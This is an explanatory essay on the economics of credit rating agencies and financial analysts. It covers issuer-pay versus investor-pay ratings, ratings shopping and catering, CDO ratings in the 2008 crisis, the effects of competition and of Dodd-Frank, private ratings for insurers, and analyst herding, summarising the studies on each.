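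Rating agencies cannot easily charge everyone who uses a rating. Subscribers can share it, which photocopiers made easy in the 1960s, and once subscribers have traded on it, others can infer much of the rating from the bond's price. Borrowers were easier to charge because each one wanted its own rating. The agencies began charging them in stages from 1968. Moody's started charging companies in October 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

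The timing is odd, because the agencies had just failed in public. The division of Moody's that graded short-term company debt had rated Penn Central's debt "prime" until three weeks before the railway company went bankrupt in 1970. But the bankruptcy also frightened lenders, and borrowers probably became more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure those lenders. Then in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began basing the amount of capital that securities dealers needed partly on ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. According to Smith and Wright, some SEC staff thought ratings were too unreliable for this and preferred market prices. By 1995 S&P employed 800 analysts and Moody's 560.

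### What changed when S&P began to charge

For almost four years, until July 1974, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds while S&P did not. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging companies. S&P's ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

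S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved borrowers roughly 10 basis points in yield, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality, where a better rating was worth more to the borrower.

Moody's makes a good benchmark because its ratings should also have risen if companies had become safer after 1974, and because the SEC's 1975 rule gave both agencies the same new temptations. But the comparison can't show which agency was right. A borrower who hires an agency can show it private plans and accounts, so S&P may have raised its ratings because it had learned more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a direct reply, supports this explanation. It reports that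 companies went on to earn higher profits when issuer-paid ratings were the more optimistic ones, and that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults once borrowers paid them.

S&P may have both learned more about its new clients and gone easier on those who paid most. The increase was concentrated among high-fee bonds, which suggests favouritism, although private information may also be most useful for large or risky borrowers. The 1974 switch is therefore good evidence that ratings depend on who pays, but much weaker evidence that the quality of ratings fell.

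### Shopping needs no dishonest agency

Ratings can be too high for two reasons. In ratings shopping, a borrower seeks several ratings and publishes the most favourable, so published ratings can be too high even if no agency does anything wrong. In ratings catering, an agency relaxes its standards to win or keep the borrower's business.

To see how shopping works, imagine that every agency is honest but imprecise. Each one's error, measured in notches, follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the errors are independent. A borrower who asks one agency gets the right rating on average. A borrower who asks two and publishes the higher one gets the average of the two errors plus half the gap between them:

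max(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2.

The first part averages zero. The difference e₁ − e₂ has a standard deviation of √2, so its average absolute value is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. Half of that is 0.56, so the published rating is too high by 0.56 notch on average. For the highest of three ratings, the average error is 3/(2√π), or 0.85 notch.

The effect can be larger where a threshold matters. If a bond deserves to be one notch below investment grade, any one agency has a 16% chance of rating it at least one notch too high, but the chance that at least one of three agencies will do so is 40%.

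Borrowers gain less from shopping for ratings when agencies make the same mistakes. If the two agencies' errors had a correlation of 0.75, the 0.56 would fall to 0.28. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) builds on this point. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, so a borrower gains little by seeking several ratings. They disagree more about complicated securities, and once the disagreement is large enough, borrowers start to shop. Ratings then become inflated even though no agency has changed its behaviour, and sellers have a reason to make their securities even more complicated.

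Skreta and Veldkamp assumed that investors take the published rating at face value. Investors who knew they were seeing the highest of three ratings could subtract 0.85 of a notch and be right on average. In practice, investors often don't know how many agencies a borrower approached. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, point out that the bias would disappear if borrowers or agencies had to disclose every preliminary rating.

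### When leniency pays

Catering is a decision by the agency, and Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled it in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, the agency finds out whether a bond is good or bad and tells the borrower what rating it will give. The borrower pays only if it wants the rating published. An honest agency therefore earns nothing from a bad bond. A lenient one collects the fee, but if the bond defaults, investors stop believing its ratings and it loses its future business. Roughly, leniency pays when

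fee > chance of getting caught × value of future business.

Suppose an agency earns a fee for overrating a bond but loses future business worth ten times that fee if the bond defaults. If it expects 40% of such bonds to default, the expected loss is four fees for each one earned, so it rates honestly. In a boom, the same bonds might default only 5% of the time, at least for a while. The expected loss is then half a fee, and overrating becomes profitable. It is more profitable still when a client brings many deals, because refusing to overrate one bond may cost the agency several fees.

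The agency's fee depends on investors who accept ratings without considering what the agency gains from them. These investors pay more for a bond with a good rating, and the borrower shares the extra money with the agency. If all investors were sceptical, an inflated rating wouldn't help sell bonds, so no borrower would pay for one. Bolton and co-authors also expected more ratings inflation in booms for this reason, since investors are more trusting then.

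Some investors may want inflated ratings without being fooled by them. A fund manager whose rules allow only investment-grade bonds can earn a higher return by buying a risky bond with a generous rating. Banks and insurers can hold less capital against such a bond. *Ratings Reform* notes that investors also dislike downgrades of bonds they already own. In these cases, the fund's customers or the regulator may be the ones who take the rating at face value.

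### Mortgage securities and CDOs

In the early 2000s the agencies earned a growing share of their income from rating a product that suited both shopping and catering. A bank pooled several thousand mortgages and sold claims on the payments, divided into layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and reached the top one only after wiping out everything below it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeated the process with a pool of existing bonds, often the lower tranches of mortgage deals. The agency decided how much of each deal could be rated AAA, and the bank made more money when that share was larger.

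*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the size of the AAA portion of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the size implied by one leading rating agency's own main model. The agency often made the AAA portion larger than its model implied. The CDOs that did worst under the model got the largest increases, and those with larger increases were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA.

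The deals that analysts favoured did worse than the others, which suggests that the analysts had not spotted strengths the model missed. This weakens a defence an agency could offer, that analysts should use their judgement because models leave things out.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), by Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson, examined which of the two was to blame. If banks were only shopping, CDOs with a single AAA rating should have been riskier, since another agency may have refused to give them one. Investors apparently thought so, because they paid more for CDOs that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA. Yet AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. Each agency had also made more generous adjustments when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. These results suggest catering, but they don't rule out shopping. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*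 (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) also cites work on CDOs with results consistent with shopping.

Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012) that mortgage securities sold by large issuers in 2004–06 later lost more value than similarly rated securities from small issuers. Investors had demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities from the start, so they seem to have suspected that the rating agencies favoured their biggest clients.

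The agencies profited greatly from this. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to investigate the crash. Borrowers also rewarded higher ratings in the quieter municipal bond market. After Moody's and Fitch moved municipal bonds to their more generous global scales in 2010, both earned larger fees and gained market share.

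### Did the ratings change what happened?

Inflated ratings were bad forecasts, but they were performative only if they affected defaults. The usual story is that AAA ratings attracted investors who would otherwise have stayed away, their money inflated a housing bubble, and the downgrades then helped bring down the financial system. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

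Part of the first step can be measured from American bank capital rules. Under the rules in force from 2002, a bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it kept, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities made from such loans. The AAA rating also allowed funds that required a minimum rating to buy these securities. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) puts sales of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) at $509 billion in 2006. It is hard to believe that sales would have been nearly as large without the top ratings, but this is an inference, because nobody observed the same market with stricter ratings.

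Easy money could have first prevented defaults and later caused them. Most subprime loans started with a low interest rate, and Lucas explains that borrowers usually refinanced before it rose. As long as investors kept buying the bonds, a borrower in difficulty could take out a new loan or sell the house for more than the debt. Few defaulted, and the high ratings looked right. When lending stopped in 2007, the same sort of borrower faced higher payments and could no longer refinance or sell for enough to repay the debt. The ratings may therefore have been self-fulfilling for several years and then self-defeating, because they helped to finance loans that borrowers could repay only while new lending continued. This explanation fits the facts well, but nobody has measured how much of the boom or the bust came from the ratings rather than from low interest rates, careless lenders and a general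 belief that house prices would keep rising.

Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006, by the commission's figures. It is not clear that the mass downgrades of 2007–08 did the damage, because investors expected heavy losses well before the agencies did. Traders could insure against losses on groups of subprime bonds, and Lucas reads the price of this insurance as a forecast. By the end of 2007, the price implied losses of 71–81% on bonds originally rated BBB−. The following April, analysts at UBS named 292 subprime bonds that they expected to lose principal. S&P still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. A downgrade this late gives investors little new information, though it can still force a bank to find capital or a fund to sell.

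Lucas concludes from these figures that S&P's analysts were simply bad at their job, since hardly anyone was issuing new subprime bonds by then and S&P had no fees to gain by keeping the old ratings high. He thinks decades of captive demand had left them with no need to be good at it. His argument suggests that fees don't explain everything, but S&P had other reasons to delay. Downgrading the bonds meant admitting error and inviting lawsuits, and it hurt banks that brought S&P other business. Lucas also wrote some of the UBS research against which he judges S&P, and UBS lost tens of billions of dollars on American mortgage securities despite having a good forecast in-house.

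The insurer AIG provides the most direct evidence that a downgrade did harm. It had sold banks protection against losses on CDOs, and many of the contracts required it to hand over cash as security if the CDOs lost value or if the agencies downgraded AIG itself. The link between a downgrade and a demand for cash was therefore written into the contracts and doesn't have to be inferred from statistics. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Moody's, S&P and Fitch all downgraded AIG. The banks could then demand more than $10 billion in extra security, which AIG couldn't find, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

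It is unclear whether the downgrade caused AIG's collapse. AIG had already handed over billions because the CDOs had lost value, and it was also losing cash in its securities lending business. It might well have needed a rescue within weeks anyway. Such contracts also put the agencies in an awkward position, because an accurate opinion about a company's weakness can make it fail, while withholding that opinion misleads everyone else. Sangiorgi and Spatt describe a general tension of this kind between accurate ratings and good economic outcomes when ratings affect borrowers.

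### The case for letting borrowers pay

Issuer-paid ratings are free for everyone to read. Sangiorgi and Spatt think this is a serious advantage, because an agency that sells ratings to investors wants to keep bond prices uninformative. If prices already reflected what the agency knew, nobody would need to subscribe.

Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* studies Egan-Jones, an agency funded mainly by subscriptions from institutional investors. When more of its clients held a company's bonds, it rated the company more optimistically, was slower to downgrade it and was less accurate. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither type was consistently better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient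 and at best equally accurate. Egan-Jones revised its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

Defenders also argue that reputation keeps the agencies honest. The record for ordinary companies partly supports them. In S&P's long-run figures, fewer than 1% of companies rated AAA defaulted within ten years, compared with about 3% of those rated BBB and more than 20% of those rated B. These companies also pay for their ratings, so payment by the borrower can't fully explain what went wrong with mortgage ratings. The number of customers probably matters. Thousands of companies buy ratings and few are important to an agency's profits, whereas a small group of investment banks arranged most mortgage deals and could take the next one to another agency.

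But ratings can rank risk correctly and still be inflated. If an agency raised every rating below the top by one notch, the riskier companies would still have the lower grades. Within a single mortgage deal, the ranking is almost automatic, because the top tranche can't lose money until the tranches below it have been wiped out. Investors needed to know how often AAA mortgage securities would fail, and the ratings were badly wrong about that.

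A newer defence of charging the rated company depends on ratings changing behaviour. In *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model an agency that can observe a company's basic prospects and how hard its managers work. Investors, who want to trade profitably, will pay for information about the prospects. The company will pay for a rating that also responds to effort, because good work then lets it refinance its debt on better terms. Knowing this, managers work harder, and the company becomes safer. If this effect is large, switching to investor-pays would make companies riskier even if it made ratings more informative. So far this is a theoretical possibility, with no estimate of how much effort is at stake.

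### Has the inflation stopped?

S&P paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its mortgage-related ratings, and Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017. The agencies had long blamed the complexity of those products. Herpfer and Maturana therefore studied much simpler products, company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. A $2.25 billion loan to Disney in 2005 is typical. Disney paid 13 basis points over a benchmark rate if S&P rated it A+ or A, and 14 if the rating fell to A−. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year.

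Contracts like this put a price on each downgrade, and Herpfer and Maturana tested whether it affected the agencies' decisions. They followed 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, the chance of a downgrade was about 2.6%. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation (about 12 basis points) higher, that chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of roughly a quarter. Costlier downgrades also came about five months later than less costly ones.

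Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because the comparison follows the same borrowers over time and the results also hold within individual loans after signing. The agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, and there was some evidence that they were more reluctant with more profitable clients. When the interest rate depended on accounting ratios instead, downgrades were not less likely when a worse ratio would have cost the borrower more.

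The agencies might have held back from downgrading because the higher interest would weaken the borrower enough to justify the lower rating. This seems unlikely, because the median cost of a downgrade was $520,000 a year, while the average loan was $914 million and most borrowers were investment grade. Companies with costlier downgrades were also closer to default, on a standard measure, than others with the same rating, as one would expect if their ratings were too high.

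Herpfer and Maturana found that this reluctance was about as strong after the financial crisis as before it, and no weaker after the settlements. But their data end in 2016, so they cover only a short period after S&P's settlement and none after Moody's.

The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged about 6% more than the average margin when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. Much of the extra yield disappeared within a year of the loan being made, so the mutual funds and other investors who bought the loans got less compensation for the same doubtful ratings. Bond investors may be better protected when they have a second rating to compare. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that these investors demanded higher yields on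 bonds whose issuer-paid rating was above the investor-paid one.

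## Does competition between rating agencies make ratings more accurate?

Moody's, S&P and Fitch had more than 90% of the ratings market in 2008, and politicians, regulators and investors have long hoped that more competition would make ratings more accurate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) quotes the head of the American fund industry's trade body, who told the Senate that robust competition was the best way to keep ratings reliable. European rules now require borrowers who hire two or more agencies to consider including a small one. But a borrower disappointed with its rating can also seek a higher one from a new agency.

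### Why a rival could help or hurt

In the model by Bolton and co-authors, an agency rates honestly as long as the fee for an inflated rating is smaller than the loss it expects from getting caught. Sangiorgi and Spatt explain that competition can both increase and reduce this loss. It increases the loss because customers can leave a disgraced agency more easily when it has rivals. But rivals also push down fees, which reduces the loss because the agency has less future profit to lose.

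As a hypothetical example of how the two effects could combine, suppose an inflated rating earns one extra fee and investors detect the inflation 40% of the time.

| Number of agencies | Each agency's future profits, in fees | Share it loses if caught | Expected loss from inflating, in fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Two | 5 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Six | 1.5 | 100% | 0.6 |

A single agency would inflate its ratings because its customers can't leave. Two agencies would be honest because each expects to lose more by inflating ratings than the fee it would gain. Six agencies would inflate their ratings because each has so little business to lose. With other numbers, the best market might have four agencies, or one.

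An agency's honesty also depends on what else it sells. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency that earns some of its income from rating complex products and the rest from other work. The threat of losing investors' trust keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from the other work. If complex products are its main business, it is sometimes lax, and it always inflates their ratings once its reputation is good enough. By then investors trust it about as much as they ever will, so it would gain little from more honesty, and their trust makes inflated ratings easy to sell. Mathis and co-authors point out that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote.

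Their argument concerns the sources of an agency's income, but a rival that took some of the safe income would weaken the threat in the same way. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2022), in *Credit rating and competition*, modelled the rivalry directly and found that an agency was more likely to inflate ratings when it had one rival than when it had none. In the model, a new agency made the economy better off if it had a good reputation and worse off if it had a poor one.

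### Fitch becomes a serious competitor

Fitch was founded in 1913 but remained much smaller than Moody's and S&P until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew, partly by merging with or buying other agencies. In the median American industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

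Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to test the effect of competition. They compared changes in Moody's and S&P's ratings between industries where Fitch gained a lot of market share and those where it gained little. S&P's ratings of companies rose more where Fitch gained more. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the rise was equivalent to upgrading one company in five by one notch, or one in nine after adjusting for each company's finances. The effect was stronger for companies with a lot of debt, which gain most from a better rating.

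Ratings also became less informative. The link between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's market share was at the 75th percentile than in those where it was at the 25th. Where Fitch had 13% of the market, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had 31%.

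The default figures are the most striking but the least reliable, because they come from fewer than 200 defaults and the calculation doesn't adjust for the year. Fitch was growing throughout the period, so the calculation partly compares earlier years with later ones. When Becker and Milbourn let the link between ratings and defaults vary by year and by industry, the estimated effect of Fitch's share fell by about half and was only weakly significant.

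They also tested other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or making higher profits. Companies' accounts predicted defaults about as well in industries where Fitch was strong as in others, so Fitch had not moved into industries where defaults were unusually hard to predict. Ratings shopping can't explain much either, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every American corporate bond, whether or not the borrower pays them.

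Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the evidence and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for differences that stay constant, but an industry can also change in ways that its accounts don't record. If retailers became safer in such a way while Fitch happened to be gaining share among them, S&P would have been right to raise their ratings.

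Bae and co-authors probably have the better case about the level of ratings. The effect Becker and Milbourn found was modest, and it shrank when they added controls. They tried to get round the problem by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 share, but the resulting estimates, though much larger, varied so widely that they advised against relying on the size. The loss of information is harder to explain by differences between industries. A safer industry deserves higher ratings, but its safety doesn't explain why ratings would become worse at separating its weak companies from its strong ones. On either reading, Fitch's growth did not make its two larger rivals' ratings more accurate, which advocates of competition had hoped it would.

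Evidence from other countries gives Becker and Milbourn some support. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and found that S&P became stricter after its share of a region's market grew. When its share was high, it downgraded about half as many newly rated companies within three years as when its share was low, and upgraded nearly twice as many. Its first ratings seem to have been too generous where it had less market power.

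Hung and co-authors also looked at Japan, where the SEC officially recognised a local agency, JCR, in 2007. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies then rose compared with its ratings elsewhere in the region. But a summary of the research from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) gives JCR's market share as about 70% when it was recognised and 60% afterwards, which is odd if recognition made JCR a stronger competitor.

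Strict ratings can be inaccurate too. By 2016 S&P was rating American companies 2.6 notches lower than it would have rated similar companies in 1994, although default rates had fallen. Hung and colleagues found that companies with unexpectedly low ratings went on to have less debt. Some of these ratings may have been self-defeating, because a company that can't borrow as much is less likely to default.

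### Newcomers that did some good

The result was better when S&P itself began rating insurers' ability to pay claims, a business that A.M. Best had dominated for decades. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that S&P required more of insurers than A.M. Best did for a similar grade, rather than offering higher grades to attract customers.

Insurers still bought S&P's ratings, because A.M. Best gave the same grade to companies of different strength. The stronger companies within a grade wanted to stand out, and only a stricter agency could help them do it. Those that hired S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, suggest two reasons why this case differed from Fitch's. Insurance ratings largely serve consumers rather than professional investors, and going from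 one agency to two may not have the same effect as going from two to three.

In 2014 Han Xia studied another kind of newcomer, Egan-Jones, which was paid by investors and had begun covering different companies at different times. After it started covering a company, S&P's rating of that company responded more closely to the company's credit risk, and S&P's rating changes carried more information. Egan-Jones didn't compete for the fees S&P earned from borrowers, so it left S&P's future profits largely intact. But it gave investors other ratings to compare with S&P's, which could make S&P look slow or generous. This evidence may be weaker because Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it picked companies its clients were starting to worry about, S&P's analysts might have begun paying more attention to them anyway.

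Which newcomer gains ground also seems to matter for governments' ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share. They were lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS was relatively lenient.

### S&P tries to win back lost business

Commercial mortgage securities are bonds backed by loans on property such as offices, shops and hotels. About a third of the deals, known as fusion deals, combine some large loans with many smaller ones. In July 2011, after investors asked questions, S&P discovered that it had calculated how comfortably the properties' income covered the loan payments one way in its reports on fusion deals and another way in its ratings. S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, and the deal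 collapsed. For more than a year, nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal.

S&P lost its customers after it stopped a sale over its own mistake, and bond defaults played no part. This is unlikely to encourage other agencies to admit their own mistakes.

In 2012 S&P published new criteria, which some investors called lenient. Several agencies usually rate the same bond, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's ratings directly with those from Moody's and Fitch. S&P had not been more generous before the episode. Afterwards its ratings were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than the others', with larger gaps on big deals and on deals from banks that issued a lot of these bonds. S&P's ratings did not change in this way for other commercial mortgage securities, where it had not been shut out. The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), adds that S&P partly recovered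 the number of deals it was hired to rate.

There was no gap before 2011, even though banks could already pick S&P for the deals it happened to rate generously. That makes such ratings shopping a less likely explanation for the gap. The inflation was small, a fraction of a notch, but it appeared just where S&P needed customers. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million over its conduct in this market, and to stop rating fusion deals for a year.

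New agencies behaved much the same way. By the middle of the decade, seven or eight agencies were competing to rate commercial mortgage securities. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Sean Flynn and Andra Ghent found that newcomers to structured finance gave higher ratings than the established agencies. They also found suggestive evidence that the established agencies rated more generously as the newcomers gained market share.

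### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

After the financial crisis, Congress tried to make bad ratings more expensive for the agencies. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, investors suing an agency had to show that it knew a rating was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Under the act, they only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies.

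Nobody sues an agency for rating a healthy company too low, so the safest response to the Dodd-Frank Act was to lower ratings across the board. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found signs of this in corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012. After the act, the odds that an otherwise similar bond was rated junk were 19% higher. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. The changes were largest in industries where Fitch was a weak competitor and the two bigger agencies had the most profit to protect.

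Dimitrov and co-authors also report that the odds of a false warning rose by 84%, but this figure deserves less weight. They counted a junk rating as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year, and most junk bonds don't, even when their ratings are right. The economy was also recovering after July 2010, which would have produced more such cases anyway, although they tried to adjust for economic conditions. The weaker response to downgrades is better evidence that ratings had lost some of their information.

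The act also tried to make agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the documents used to sell a bond, an attempt that Sangiorgi and Spatt call "spectacularly unsuccessful". The agencies immediately refused to let borrowers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities.

Congress also told federal regulators to stop using ratings in their rules, which could have reduced banks' demand for inflated ratings. But regulators did not finish some of the changes until 2013, and the instruction did not apply to the states, which regulate American insurance companies.

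### Private ratings and life insurers

State regulators, who work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), usually rely on a bond's agency rating to decide how much capital a life insurer must hold against it. Life insurers have been buying more private debt, and much of it has only a private rating, which the agency shows to the investors and regulators but doesn't publish. Smaller agencies issue many of these private ratings.

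NAIC analysts compared private ratings of 109 investments with their own assessments. The private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average, and the gap was wider for smaller agencies than for large ones. The sample was small and not random. An insurer that dislikes the official assessment has a good reason to look for a private one, so the average gap across all private ratings could be smaller. The official analysts might also be too strict, and it will take years of default data to tell.

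In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies had commercial reasons to give insurers' private investments generous ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has adopted a procedure, effective January 2026, that lets its analysts challenge a rating if it differs from their view by three notches or more.

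Outsiders have little chance of spotting an inflated private rating. They can't see it, and the debt rarely trades, so there is no market price to compare it with. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (2022) describes a model in which trading by well-informed investors can push agencies towards greater accuracy, though not in every case. Private debt largely lacks such trading. Egan-Jones has become a prominent supplier of private ratings, which borrowers can pay for. It seems to have pushed S&P to rate more accurately when investors were paying it, but it now has more reason to please borrowers.

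### Who chooses the agency?

Across these markets, who chooses the agency seems to matter more than how many agencies there are. S&P's ratings rose in 1974 when it began charging borrowers, although it had no more competitors than before. Its ratings improved when investors could turn to Egan-Jones, and became more generous when it needed banks to hire it again. Corporate bonds are an intermediate case, because borrowers pay for ratings but can't stop Moody's and S&P from rating them. Competition in that market did modest or no harm.

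The insurers that hired S&P are an exception. They chose their own agency and picked a stricter one because customers could no longer tell from a high A.M. Best grade which companies were strongest. A bank selling an AAA mortgage bond has no such reason to pick a stricter agency if the buyers, or the rules they follow, treat every AAA alike.

Life insurers are a more awkward exception. As investors, they can decline to buy debt if they don't trust its rating, but a generous rating lets them hold less capital. If the investment fails, some of the loss may fall on policyholders or on the other insurers that pay into state guarantee funds. Egan-Jones's optimism about bonds its subscribers already owned raises a similar problem. Letting investors choose the agency therefore makes ratings more accurate only if those investors lose more from a wrong rating than they gain from a high one. Cole and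 Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than who pays for them has.

As a remedy, Mathis and co-authors proposed taking the choice away from both sides by having borrowers pay a central platform, which would then hire the agency. In 2010 almost two-thirds of the senators voting backed an amendment to have a public board assign agencies to structured deals, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never set up such a board. An agency that gets work regardless of its ratings has no reason to flatter borrowers, but it may also have little reason to be accurate, unless the board can identify the accurate agencies and gives them more work.

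## Do financial analysts herd, and what does their market reward?

Stock analysts ought to be easier to keep honest than rating agencies, because the companies they cover don't choose or pay them, and anyone can check a profit forecast within a few months. But analysts work for banks and brokers whose customers want more than accuracy. Fund managers who like an analyst's service send their trades, and the commissions on them, to the analyst's firm. Companies hire the same banks to sell new shares, and they like to see their shares praised. An analyst therefore has to consider how a forecast will look to these customers as well as whether it is right.

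### Reasons to hide what one knows, or exaggerate it

Suppose the consensus forecast is that a company will earn $100 million, and an analyst's own research suggests $110 million. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is halfway, at $105 million. Herding means publishing a figure closer to the consensus than $105 million.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses a model to explain why somemight do this. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Each has some private evidence, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are good. The job market judges them by what they did and how it turned out. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that good managers tend to see the same evidence while bad ones see noise, so disagreement makes both look bad. The second manager therefore copies the first and ignores any private evidence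 to the contrary.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that herding doesn't need this assumption. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of being good, and each manager's evidence is right 70% of the time. The leader sees good evidence and invests, so the follower now puts the chance at 78%. The follower then sees bad evidence, which brings the chance back to 60%. The investment is still more likely to be good than bad, so the follower will probably look cleverer by investing, as someone who saw good evidence would.

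Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, applied this kind of reasoning to earnings forecasts. In the model, analysts publish forecasts too close to earlier expectations and to those other analysts have already announced.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out how far an analyst would shift a forecast to look well informed. If investors assume that analysts are honest, they infer from a forecast of $105 million that the analyst's research pointed to $110 million. But the analyst expects profits of $105 million, so the research will probably look $5 million too high when the results come out. If the analyst instead publishes a worse forecast, $102.5 million, investors infer that the research pointed to $105 million, which is the analyst's best guess at the result, and the analyst looks better informed.

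Competition for first place instead moves forecasts away from the consensus. Newspapers and magazines rank forecasters, and the winner gets most of the attention. A forecast of $105 million is the most likely to be exactly right, but many rivals will have published numbers near the consensus and would share the credit. A forecast slightly further from the consensus has fewer rivals and is almost as likely to be right, because the probability is nearly flat around its peak. If everyone in a very large field reasons this way, our analyst publishes about $106.2 million.

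The table adds an assumption, that the consensus and the analyst's research each have a standard error of $10 million.

| What the analyst wants | Forecast | Chance that profits turn out higher |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest error | $105 million | 50% |
| To look well informed to investors who take forecasts at face value | $102.5 million | 64% |
| To win a contest | $106.2 million | 43% |

Exaggeration does little harm to readers who know how large it is. Analysts in the contest go 62% of the way from the consensus to their own research, instead of half, so a reader who knows this can work back to the $110 million. Shading towards the consensus is harder to undo. Once investors expect it, analysts have a reason to shade differently, and in the model no stable way of forecasting reveals their exact evidence. In the simplest version, they can convey only whether their research came out above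 or below the consensus. Analysts whose research pointed to $110 million and $130 million would both publish $105.6 million.

This assumes that analysts know no more about their own ability than the market does. Analysts who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate even without a contest, because well-informed forecasts tend to be further from the consensus.

### Looking for the herd

Similar forecasts don't prove herding. Suppose the consensus has a standard error of $10 million, as before, but each analyst's own research has a standard error of $30 million. An honest analyst then gives the research only a tenth of the weight and the consensus the rest. The forecasts differ from one another by about $3 million and miss the result by about $9.5 million, so an outsider might well conclude that the analysts are herding, even though all of them are honest. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in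 *Experts' earning forecasts*, reported pronounced herding among analysts in several countries, partly because the forecasts varied so little compared with their errors. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, reject that inference because honest forecasts can show the same pattern. Surprises that hit a whole industry also make honest analysts appear to herd, because everyone's errors go in the same direction.

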